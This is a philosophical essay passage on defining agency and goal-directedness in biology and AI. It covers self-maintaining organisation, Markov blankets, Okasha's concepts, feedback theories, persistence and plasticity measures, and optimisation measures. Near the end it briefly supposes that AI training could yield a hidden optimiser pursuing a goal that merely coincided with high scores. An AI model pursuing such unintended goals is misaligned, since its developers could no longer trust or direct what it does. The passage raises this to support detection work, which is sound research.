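*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned this idea into a definition. It says that a scientific definition must capture what people mean by a word and be precise enough to apply, and that these aims pull against each other. It therefore accepts the standard of fit, along with something like Carnap's demand for exactness, and it judges most existing definitions not exact enough. Russell and Norvig's textbook, for example, counts as an agent anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This doesn't tell us what acting is, which is much of what a definition of agency should explain.

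Barandiaran and colleagues start from the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system sets its own boundary with its environment. A gas in a container fails this condition, because only the container holds it together. So does a "workplace" consisting of a table, a lamp and a computer, which belong together only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. A bacterium meets it, because its metabolism makes the membrane that encloses it, and the membrane in turn keeps the metabolism going. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots usually count as single things only because their parts are joined and because people judge their performance as a whole.

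They defend this condition by arguing that the alternative leads to a regress. If an observer has to decide where an agent ends, the observer must be an agent too, so a second observer has to decide where the first one ends, and so on. This shows that some agents must have boundaries that nobody gave them, but not that all agents must. People could have boundaries of their own and decide where a robot ends, and the robot might still be an agent.

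Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues consider two ways to make this precise and find a counterexample to each. The first is that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, as a bacterium does when it swims but not when a current carries it along. But gliding is something a bird does, even though the wind supplies most of the energy. The second is to look for statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. But someone who dives off a cliff is acting and someone who falls off it is not, even though they move in much the same way except for a split second at the top.

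They settle for a weaker requirement, that the system can alter the terms on which it interacts with its environment. They write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions that govern how the two affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since the change in each depends on both. The equation for p breaks the symmetry by letting the state of the system change one of the conditions, p, over some interval T. For instance, when the diver's muscles contract, they end the diver's contact with the rock, after which gravity and the air determine most of what happens. For the bacterium, p could be how often its flagella reverse their rotation.

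A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a kitten whose mother pulls it close to keep it warm. A thermostat arguably does, because its switch changes how heat flows into the room. If so, the definition can exclude thermostats only through its requirements of individuality or normativity.

Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors are not actions, because they don't aim at anything. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. But a bacterium can fail to get enough food, and the standard is its own because it can continue to exist only under certain conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that an observer's standards don't count. When we say that a thermostat has failed, we are presumably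 applying our own standard, since the thermostat doesn't need the room to be warm.

The table gives Barandiaran and colleagues' verdicts on five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
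| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts apply to particular interactions. The kitten is not an agent when it is being warmed, but it presumably is one when it crawls towards its mother. This avoids the awkwardness of many definitions, which would have to call the person with Parkinson's disease either an agent or not, whatever the person was doing.

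None of the five cases fails only the individuality condition. Barandiaran and colleagues regard individuality as a precondition for asymmetry and normativity, so in their view there could be no such case. But then asymmetry and normativity would together be sufficient for agency, which they deny. A robot would have been a better test than a gas. A robot doesn't make or maintain itself, but many people would say that it does things and can fail at them. They would need to be persuaded that an agent must make and maintain itself.

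The cases also rely entirely on intuition. Barandiaran and colleagues say they based their analysis on common usage to avoid contradicting people's intuitions. They conclude that the conditions are sufficient because they find it very hard to imagine something that meets all three and isn't an agent. This is a reasonable way to find out what people mean by "action", but it can't show that the three conditions are related. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves ask whether they have merely produced an "ad-hoc list".

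### From a list of features to what produces them

They respond with what they call a generative definition, which describes a kind of organisation that would produce all three features. Chemists made a similar advance when they defined water as H₂O. In simplified form, a system is an agent in some interaction with its environment if:

- it is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible, and each would tend to run down if isolated;
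- it depends on certain conditions that in turn depend on its environment, meaning the outside processes that affect it and that it affects;
- it alters the constraints on the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes.

In the bacterium, mutual dependence determines what belongs to the system. The reactions that build the membrane belong to it because they and the rest of the cell depend on each other. The sugar in the water is not part of the system, because it would be there without the cell. Norms arise because the network of reactions can break down, which makes some changes better for it than others. The asymmetry arises because the cell alters how it interacts with the water in ways that help it survive.

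This definition improves on the list. It isn't circular, because it avoids the words "action" and "goal", and it specifies what researchers should look for inside a system. It also differs sharply from definitions based on prediction. If a tiny robot copied the bacterium's movements exactly, Orseau and colleagues' calculation would give both the same probability of being an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would count the robot as an agent only if its processes also sustained one another.

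The definition doesn't require an agent to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that patterns of brain activity, habits and social processes might also form networks that sustain themselves. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner contains no self-sustaining network, but a different machine might, and Abel and colleagues have since applied similar conditions to artificial systems.

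The candle flame, which caused trouble for metabolic definitions of life, comes close to meeting this definition too. Its heat vaporises the wax and the burning vapour produces more heat, so each process depends on the other. The hot air rises and draws in fresh oxygen, which helps to keep the flame alight. We can exclude the flame by requiring an agent to regulate itself in response to how it is doing. Thompson explicitly requires this, arguing that self-production isn't enough for purposes or norms, and that an organism also needs what Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the ability to monitor and regulate its self-production. Barandiaran and colleagues clearly intend something similar. But as they define "adaptive", a change only has to help maintain the system, and the flame's draught does that.

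If we insist on self-monitoring, the bacterium becomes a difficult case. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Its receptors respond to the molecule whether or not it nourishes the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a subsystem which follows a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts on the system like an outside constraint. The chemotaxis that Adler observed may then not be the cell's own action. The bacterium in their table has chemotaxis that depends on its metabolism, and experiments would have to show how well *E. coli* fits that description. Biologists could therefore discover that they were wrong about a textbook example, which counts in favour of the definition.

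### Do pendulums infer anything?

Barandiaran and colleagues require a boundary that the system makes for itself. Researchers who use the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, can require much less. According to the principle, anything that remains distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called free energy. Free energy is never lower than "surprise", which is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of a sensory state s under a model of how such states arise. A system that keeps its free energy low therefore stays mostly in states that are probable for that kind of system, such as having enough sugar in the case of a bacterium.

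The boundary in this theory is a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates a system from its surroundings in a statistical sense. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

This means that once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. The blanket includes sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a bacterium, the receptors would be sensory and the flagella active. Friston and others argue that the internal states then behave as if they were inferring what is outside and acting to bring about what they expect. They call this active inference.

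Things much simpler than a bacterium can also have Markov blankets. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff et al., 2018) describes two pendulums that hang from a movable beam. As each pendulum swings, it moves the beam slightly, and the beam moves the other pendulum, until their swings become coordinated. We can then infer something about one pendulum's motion from the other's. But if we already know how the beam is moving, we learn nothing more from the other pendulum, so the beam is a Markov blanket between them. Each pendulum therefore performs active inference in this very thin sense. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) reports that researchers have said much the same of pebbles and of Watt governors, the devices that regulate the speed of steam engines.

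If a definition of agency should match intuition, pendulums are a decisive counterexample to any definition that treats active inference as sufficient. If the aim is to draw useful distinctions, whether pendulums are a problem depends on what the definition is for. A physicist who wants one mathematical description of all coupled systems loses nothing by including them, and may even benefit. But a biologist can't use a principle that applies equally to pebbles to identify what is special about bacteria.

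Kirchhoff and colleagues warn against concluding that everything with a Markov blanket is autonomous. They distinguish the pendulums' "mere active inference" from adaptive active inference, in which a system can change how it relates to its surroundings because it models the likely consequences of its possible actions. A pendulum has no such model and only responds to the beam.

This distinction excludes the pendulums, but it may also exclude the bacterium. In its basic mechanism, *E. coli* only compares the present concentration of sugar with the concentration a few seconds ago. It doesn't need to estimate what would happen if it tumbled now. A rule that works well because of its history is not the same as a model of the future, although one could say that evolution has built the estimate into the rule, since swimming on while the sugar is increasing has usually helped. If we count such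 a rule as a model, we need some other reason to say that the pendulum has none.

Bruineberg and colleagues raised a different objection in 2022. Markov blankets began as a tool for simplifying statistical models by identifying which variables a modeller can ignore when she predicts another one. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle often go from this use to claiming that a Markov blanket is a real boundary between an organism and the world, which the mathematics alone can't establish. In the pendulum example, suppose that the pendulums also push each other very slightly through the air. If the modeller adds the air to her model, the beam alone no longer separates the pendulums, so it is no longer a Markov blanket, even though the pendulums haven't changed.

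Some researchers who use active inference accept this limit. *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* treats synchronised pendulums as part of the natural world and the free energy principle as a tool that scientists construct. It argues that if a model of social life succeeds, that justifies using Markov blankets in it, without any claim about what exists. On that view, having a Markov blanket can't replace individuality in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, because an observer chose the model's variables.

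### Two reasons to call an organism an agent

Biology textbooks rarely index the word "agent". In 2023, the philosopher Samir Okasha identified two reasons for introducing the word into biology. Some people think that organisms really are agents, and that this distinguishes them from rocks, organs, tissues and species. Others think that treating organisms as if they were agents helps us understand how their behaviour evolved. For example, a biologist might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it. This can be a good way to explain why natural selection favoured the behaviour, even if the rat never has such a thought.

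Okasha then distinguished four concepts of an agent. The table's verdicts on the bacterium follow from what he says about each, though he doesn't directly discuss bacteria as rational agents.

| Concept | Requirement | What else it covers | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Behaviour with an internal immediate cause | Hearts, mitochondria, many machines | Yes |
| Intelligent | Sensing the environment and changing behaviour in response | Thermostats, robots, the immune system | Yes |
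| Rational | Choices consistent enough to fit a utility function | Economic decision-makers, possibly some insects and birds | Doubtful |
| Intentional | Behaviour caused by beliefs, desires and intentions | Humans, possibly many vertebrates | No |

The minimal concept comes from Fred Dretske's observation that a rat does something when it moves its paw, but not when a scientist moves the paw for it. Even this concept excludes a species, because extinction is something that happens to a species when its members die. The concept is much looser than the "minimal" agency of Barandiaran and colleagues, who also require norms.

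The rational concept comes from economics and concerns only an agent's choices, not what goes on in its head. It requires, for example, that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When an animal's choices meet conditions like this, we can assign each option a number so that the animal always picks the option with the highest number. Researchers have tested whether rats, pigeons and insects choose this consistently.

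Bacteria fall far short of the intentional concept of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues note that *E. coli* doesn't even have access to its own movement through space. It senses only the rise and fall of one quantity over time, and only an observer can see that it is swimming up a gradient.

Okasha matched these concepts to the two reasons for calling organisms agents. If the aim is to say what is distinctive about organisms, he thinks the intelligent concept comes closest but is too broad, because thermostats and the immune system also meet it. The concept does not require autonomy. Barandiaran and colleagues designed their definition to add that requirement, and it excludes the thermostat. But a neutrophil, a white blood cell that crawls after bacteria and engulfs them, also maintains itself and regulates its movements, so it would presumably count as an agent even though it is only part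 of an organism. This would be a problem for someone who wanted to distinguish organisms from their parts, but not for the science writer Philip Ball, who includes neutrophils among the living entities whose activity biologists should explain, in a survey published by the John Templeton Foundation (2023).

Okasha recommends the intentional or the rational concept for understanding evolution. The explanation of the rat's behaviour uses the intentional one. The biologist Alan Grafen uses something close to the rational one when he treats an organism as if it were choosing its own traits to maximise inclusive fitness, a measure of reproductive success that includes effects on relatives. A critic would have to show that treating organisms as if they were agents leads biologists to false conclusions about evolution. Objecting that bacteria have no desires is not enough, because nobody who uses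 the concept this way claims that they do.

### Does biology need the concept?

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne think that biologists should do without the concept of agency, which they call "a concept without a research program" in the subtitle of their 2025 paper, *Biological agency*. They attack the view that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physical mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Their main example is Sultan and her co-authors (2021), who argue that an "agency perspective" could help fill gaps in evolutionary biology, such as how insect wings and the mammalian placenta first arose. Supporters of agency sometimes say they are correcting a very old mistake. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, for example, follows the historian Jessica Riskin in tracing the exclusion of agency from biology to the spread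 of mechanistic thinking since the seventeenth century.

DiFrisco and Gawne give the example of *E. coli* switching from one sugar to another. The bacterium normally digests glucose. When glucose is scarce and lactose is available, two regulatory proteins switch on a group of genes called the lac operon, which enables the cell to digest lactose instead. DiFrisco and Gawne think it is more useful to say that the cell has two stable states, and to explain how it switches between them, than to say that it has chosen lactose, because biologists can test that explanation. They add that some non-living chemical reactions also switch between stable patterns. If switching were enough to count as making a choice, those chemicals would be agents too.

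DiFrisco and Gawne also ask how anyone could find out what an organism's goals are. If a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, we could say that its goal was to specialise or that its goal was to die. Some earlier theories define a system's goal as the state it tends to reach from many starting points and despite disturbances, but animals reliably tend towards death in this way, and death isn't their goal. They conclude that outside human psychology, and perhaps that of a few other animals, a "goal" is just what natural selection has adapted an organism to achieve.

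Their most striking example is *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. The males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop internal bleeding and die soon afterwards, while males that researchers keep away from females live longer. This behaviour looks self-destructive, and we can tell it is adaptive only by counting offspring. It is also a problem for Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition requires an agent's actions to help maintain the agent. Pursuing a mate is as clear an example of action as any, but it does nothing to maintain the male. They could reply that it maintains some other self-sustaining process in him, such as a pattern of behaviour, but they would have to show that such a process exists.

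DiFrisco and Gawne's main objection is that experimenters can't manipulate agency. A biologist studying why wounds heal can block a signalling molecule, but can't remove an animal's agency to see whether its wounds still heal. In Quanta Magazine (2026), DiFrisco adds that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it throughout biology risks implying that all living things have hidden self-awareness.

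In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne that some supporters of agency claim too much. But he thinks they make a category error when they treat agency as a rival explanation, because he sees it as something for biologists to explain. Nobody wants to abolish the word "photosynthesis" because light absorption and electron transfer explain everything it refers to.

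Ball adds that natural selection doesn't explain how organisms act either. Eyes evolved by natural selection, but we still need optics and neuroscience to explain how animals see. Similarly, knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares doesn't let us predict whether a particular fox will give chase, or which way the hare will turn. Ball would like a theory of agency to explain how organisms combine hunger, danger, terrain and other factors when they act. He believes that it could also cover single cells, whose behaviour depends on much simpler feedback.

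Ball is right that something can be both a product of natural selection and in need of further explanation. DiFrisco and Gawne mostly object to people who think agency can't be explained mechanistically, and Ball doesn't think that. DiFrisco and Gawne are much less critical of definitions based on how cells maintain themselves, saying only that this work doesn't need the word "agency". The remaining dispute is whether foxes and bacteria have enough in common for one concept of agency to be useful.

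The comparison with photosynthesis doesn't help settle this. Biologists broadly agree about which organisms photosynthesise, and photosynthesis is a process with known inputs and outputs. Okasha's four concepts show that they have no such agreement about agency. Ball's questions about the fox are good, but people who study animal behaviour can already ask them without a general theory that also covers bacteria.

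Some of the disagreement is only about words. DiFrisco and Gawne reject the idea that bacteria have human agency to a lesser degree. They point out that the wingless ancestors of birds did not have a lesser degree of flight, and that saying they did would not explain how flight evolved. Ball accuses them of ruling out simpler kinds of agency by definition. The comparison with birds is a fair reply to anyone who attributes faint thoughts or choices to a bacterium, but not to someone who defines agency as self-regulation, because a bacterium that regulates itself does so fully.

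They also draw opposite lessons from Heider and Simmel's film. DiFrisco and Gawne cite it as evidence that people see purposes where there are none. Ball answers that the viewers were right to detect a purpose and wrong only about whose it was, since Heider and Simmel had planned the movements. This is ingenious, but it doesn't make intuition a better guide, because a definition of agency has to say which things are agents, and the viewers got that wrong.

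Ball also claims that agency avoids the "seemingly somewhat arbitrary" issues in defining life, because it is based on observed behaviour and its causes. One of his own examples suggests otherwise. He writes that a phage pursuing a bacterium has a goal, just as a fox pursuing a hare does. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and they can't swim or crawl, so they drift until they bump into a suitable host. Ball's description fits a neutrophil much better, since neutrophils are white blood cells that crawl after bacteria.

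A drifting phage attaches only to certain bacteria and then injects its genes, so we might still wonder whether it is an agent. Knowing exactly how it does this wouldn't settle that question, just as it doesn't settle whether the phage is alive. Ball could more easily defend the narrower claim that researchers can measure particular abilities, such as how strongly a cell's movement depends on what it senses.

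### When to talk about goals

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) try to find a middle way by separating two questions: whether something is a candidate for having goals, and whether it is useful to explain something in terms of goals. They treat agency and goal-directedness as the same thing in biology, and they don't try to decide which candidates really have goals.

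To find the candidates, they imagine moving a thing to a random place within its normal environment. It is a candidate if it can maintain itself and reproduce there, given resources. If it has to occupy a particular position in a larger system, any goals are more likely to belong to that system.

A bacterium passes, because it can usually survive and divide in another part of the same pond. A heart doesn't pass, because it works only if a surgeon connects it to the right blood vessels. An isolated human gene doesn't pass either, because a cell can't copy it without a stretch of DNA where copying begins. Most whole organisms pass, and so do honeybee colonies, which beekeepers routinely move.

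Whether something is a candidate can depend on what else is present. Retrotransposons are pieces of DNA that can copy themselves into other parts of a genome. Bourrat and Barron count those that carry instructions for the enzymes they need as candidates within the cell. Others rely on enzymes from the first kind, so they are candidates only when it is present.

The test has some of the same problems that biologists have had in defining life. In their summary, Bourrat and Barron require a candidate to reproduce, which again excludes the mule. Elsewhere they require reproduction only "where applicable", which might include the mule. They also admit that what counts as a thing's normal environment is partly arbitrary. They defend their choice as reflecting how biologists ordinarily judge such cases, and they offer the test only as a rough guide.

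Talking about something's goals can be useful whether or not it is a candidate for agency. Bourrat and Barron point out that a full mechanical explanation of the heart would fill a book, whereas "the heart is for pumping blood" is short and often all that anyone needs. Assuming that something has a purpose can also suggest what to test next.

But such explanations leave out details and can mislead. Biologists once thought worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her young. This obscured the fact that the workers collectively control her.

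We can explain a bacterium's behaviour by its search for food or by its receptors and flagella, and both explanations may be good. But if it is also fine to talk about the purpose of a heart, which is not a candidate for agency, we can't use the test to decide when to talk about goals. The test is useful because it helps us attribute a goal to the right thing. Someone who knows that the heart's purpose depends on the animal won't expect the heart to keep serving that purpose in a dish.

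### What would show that the concept is useful

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes two requirements for a scientific concept of agency, causal location and explanatory indispensability. The first is to show where agency fits among the causes that science recognises. Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition does this well, because it specifies what kind of organisation makes something an agent. The second is to show that there is something we can't explain properly without the concept. DiFrisco and Gawne's challenge concerns this second requirement, and neither Ball's reply nor the 2009 definition has met that challenge.

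The test is easier for those who only treat organisms as if they were agents. They need examples in which this led biologists to a true hypothesis they might otherwise have missed, and more of these successes than failures like the story about worker bees.

Those who think that organisms really are agents need general statements about agents that are true and that biologists can test, which is what Carnap meant by fruitfulness. Chemotaxis suggests one such statement. A bacterium that swims towards whatever fits its receptors will keep pursuing a useless chemical, but one that steers by the state of its own metabolism should give up on it and might find a new food for which it has no special receptor.

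This prediction alone wouldn't show that we need the concept of agency, because "it steers by its metabolism" explains the difference. But suppose researchers found the same contrast in immune cells, plants and animals, so that systems which regulate themselves by their own condition generally cope better with unfamiliar surroundings than systems which follow a fixed rule. These systems would work by very different mechanisms, so describing any one mechanism couldn't express the finding. Biologists would then need a concept much like the one Barandiaran and colleagues defined. If no such generalisation holds, they can explain each case by its own mechanism and don't need the concept.

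## The bottle cap and the rolling ball: definitions by outcome

A falcon changes course when its prey turns, and a heat-seeking missile does the same when its target turns. Barandiaran and colleagues would not call the missile an agent, because its parts don't sustain one another. But someone who wants to predict where the falcon and the missile will end up might find it useful to have a concept that covers both. Definitions by outcome provide one by counting a system as having a goal if it reliably brings about some result, whatever it is made of and however it came to exist.

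### Goals without purposes

Theories of this kind grew partly out of wartime engineering. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) turned this idea into a theory in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They proposed to study any object through its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that modify it). They suggested that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it.

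The philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later developed the theory. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises it with two properties that a system can have in relation to a particular outcome:

- Plasticity: the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different routes.
- Persistence: if something disturbs the system, within a certain range, it compensates and stays on course for the outcome.

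A system is goal-directed if it is both plastic and persistent. A falcon is plastic because it finds its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it flies round a tree in its way. The processes that keep a person's body at 37°C in hot and cold weather also have both properties.

Neither property is defined in terms of purposes or intentions, because the theory was meant to explain what goals are. Nagel and the others would have explained very little if they had said that a missile's goal is whatever its designer intended. They could also allow for designs that go wrong. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in 1950 that a weapon might be directed at innocent people even though its designer did not intend this.

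### A ball in a bowl

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if nudged. It therefore seems both plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say it is trying to reach the bottom. Judged by how well it matches intuition, the theory is too inclusive.

Nagel agreed that the ball should not count. According to Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, his reason was that the ball has no internal parts that respond to one another. In a homing torpedo, by contrast, several components together turn the rudder when the target ship moves and its sound arrives from a new angle. Nagel also added a condition called "orthogonality" to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law, like the ball's. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this condition somewhat obscure.

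One could defend the requirement of interacting parts as useful because an engineer can repair or redirect a torpedo by changing one component. But Nagel seems to have wanted mainly to classify cases correctly. Okasha notes that Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their theories against those judgments. Mayr held that an evolved program, such as a genetic one, guides every goal-directed process in an organism. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal.

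Okasha doubts the list deserves this much trust. It includes tadpoles turning into frogs, salamanders regrowing limbs and salmon returning to the streams where they hatched, and understanding how one of these works does nothing to explain the others. He suspects the only thing they may have in common is that they strike people as deliberate. If so, Nagel's extra conditions made his theory fit people's reactions better without making it describe a more unified set of processes.

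Okasha grants that all of these processes reliably reach an endpoint despite disturbances. This real similarity supports at least one prediction, that the process will recover if we interfere with it a little. But the ball shares the similarity, so anyone who groups things together to make this prediction has no reason to leave the ball out.

### The cat at the mousehole

The theory also had trouble with goals that a system never reaches. In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat is plainly after a mouse, but it doesn't catch one by any route. Appealing to feedback doesn't solve the problem, because a mouse that never appears sends no signals, and neither did the Holy Grail to the people who searched hard for it.

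The obvious repair is to say what the cat would do in other circumstances. Tugby shows that the most obvious versions of this fail in the same way as philosophers' later attempts to define dispositions such as fragility, the tendency to break that a glass has even if nobody ever drops it.

Suppose we say that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if it would catch one that appeared. This definition fails if the cat's owner would offer it salmon at that moment and the cat would forget about the mouse, because the cat was still waiting for a mouse until then. We could add that the cat must keep the same psychological and physical properties for long enough to make the catch, as the philosopher David Lewis proposed for dispositions. This deals with the salmon, which changes what the cat wants, but not with interference from outside. A bird of prey might always miss because its prey cast confusing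 shadows, although nothing about the bird had changed.

Such definitions can also attribute too many goals. The crouching cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so by the same reasoning it is crouching to get cream. A hawk that always wounds its prey without killing it would also seem to be trying to wound it.

A last resort is to say that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles. Nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the claim is trivial and equally true of Dennett's lectern.

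Tugby doesn't claim that every repair must fail, but he suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real "power" of a system, one that explains the system's behavior and is distinct from it. A power can exist without ever producing its result, so a system can be goal-directed even if it always fails. But this doesn't help us find out whether the cat is after a mouse or cream. Tugby also leaves open how plastic and persistent a power must be to count as goal-directed, and notes that a low threshold would include most or even all powers. The ball would then presumably count as goal-directed again.

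How much these counterexamples matter depends on what the definition is for. The salmon is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to say exactly what it is to have a goal. Someone who only wants to predict what a cat will do can settle for the claim that this cat would catch a mouse in most circumstances, and Tugby mentions a similar proposal about dispositions. The cream matters more for prediction, because a cat that wanted cream would be waiting in the kitchen, and a definition that can't tell these goals apart will lead to wrong predictions.

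### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea put the search for necessary and sufficient conditions on hold and tried to measure persistence and plasticity in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves a system makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. A system that moves at random scores about 0, and one that never moves away from the goal scores 1. To measure plasticity, they plot the length of each path to the goal against its starting distance, and fit a straight line with slope S. Plasticity is 1/S. If every path is as short as possible, the slope is 1 and so is the plasticity.

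They applied both measures to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical rose steadily towards one end. The chemical attracts the bacteria, but they can't digest it. In one stretch of the channel, the bacteria made 26,303 half-second moves, of which 13,748 (52.3%) were up the gradient. Chance alone would give 50%, so their persistence was (0.523 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.05.

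Lee and McShea also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid, and repeated this 40 times. The table also includes a ball that sinks through thick oil straight to the bottom of a bowl. Its scores follow from the formulas.

| System | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in the channel | 0.03 to 0.05 in most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the goal line is |
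| Person looking for the heat source | 0.09 to 0.48 up to 12 grid units away | 0.18 |
| Ball in thick oil | 1 | 1 |

The ball gets perfect scores, which would be absurd if the scores measured how much of an agent something is. Lee and McShea avoid this result by saying that the scores can't determine whether a system is goal-directed. Somebody has to decide that first, and Lee and McShea rely on general agreement. The measures therefore can't settle whether the ball is goal-directed, but a biologist might still use them to find out whether bacteria become less persistent when the gradient is weaker.

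Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. Their evidence for independence is that the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had the reverse. But they caution against reading much into this comparison, because the two set-ups were so different. The plasticity scores also have problems. Lee and McShea counted only the bacteria that reached the goal line while the camera was following them, which favours short paths. They measured the person's starting distance in a straight line but the path in steps along the grid, so even a perfect searcher would often have scored below 1.

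Their thought experiment is better evidence. A man who zigzags towards his goal in tiny steps is persistent but inefficient. A woman who mostly drifts but occasionally dashes a long way straight towards her goal is efficient but not persistent.

### How improbable is the result?

Yudkowsky proposed a measure that requires only the result. His *Measuring Optimization Power* concerns optimisation, which here means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. We need to know that order, and we need some way of counting the possible outcomes. We then work out what share of them are at least as good as the one that occurred. The smaller the share, the more optimisation has taken place:

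optimisation in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one / all possible outcomes)

If only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the result represents 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders, so putting them in alphabetical order scores nearly 22 bits.

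This measure improves on persistence and plasticity by giving partial credit. A Go player who loses narrowly to a champion may still have reached a better position than almost any that random moves would have produced. But the score doesn't depend on what produced the result. If a ball could lie in any of 1,024 places in a bowl and we prefer the lowest, a ball at the bottom scores 10 bits whether somebody put it there or it rolled there.

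We could avoid this by comparing the result with what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does this with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts. Gravity would almost certainly have brought the ball to the bottom, so a person who carries it there scores almost nothing. The score then depends on what we include in the default, much as Orseau and colleagues' verdict on the thermostat depended on a choice of language.

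### A cap, a liver and a hidden Go master

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected to definitions under which a system optimises for something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random.

Filan's best-known counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap, because otherwise it would evaporate or someone would knock the bottle over. The cap should therefore count as optimising for water in the bottle under a definition by outcome, but Filan thinks it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for this purpose.

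Defenders can reply that the cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser, and Filan accepts that Yudkowsky's definition excludes it for this reason. But he is uneasy about the reply, because a system might pursue a goal badly in ways that are easy to predict from its code, and he thinks such a system should still count as an optimiser.

So he offers his own liver as a second counterexample, one that is not simple to describe. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. It is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the balance much further. But he finds it wrong to say the liver optimises for his bank balance, and more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

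Several readers tried to repair the definition. One suggested that caps and livers come from something that does optimise, such as a designer or natural selection. Filan replied that this would make the Earth's crust a product of something that optimises for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no Holiday Inns without the crust. Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing equipment, which would keep the water in no matter what anyone did to stop it, whereas an ordinary cap works only in a narrow range of circumstances.

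Filan appeals to intuition in both examples, but he also has a purpose in mind. Engineers often train an AI system by searching for a program that scores well on some task. They might unknowingly select a program that is itself an optimiser, pursuing something that has only coincided with high scores so far. Filan wants them to be able to detect this from the code before they run it.

The cap and the liver are counterexamples for this purpose too. Someone who optimises for a high bank balance will look for another job after losing one, but a liver won't. If we described the liver as optimising for income, we would wrongly expect it to find other ways of making money.

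In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the same definitions also leave out cases they should include. He adapts a type of thought experiment about responsibility, in which someone decides to commit a murder without knowing that a chip in her brain would have forced her to do it if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

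In Filan's version, he is playing Go and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he disappears or starts to play terribly. Without Filan, his side would be more likely to win, so the definition implies that he isn't optimising to win, even though he is thinking hard about how to do so.

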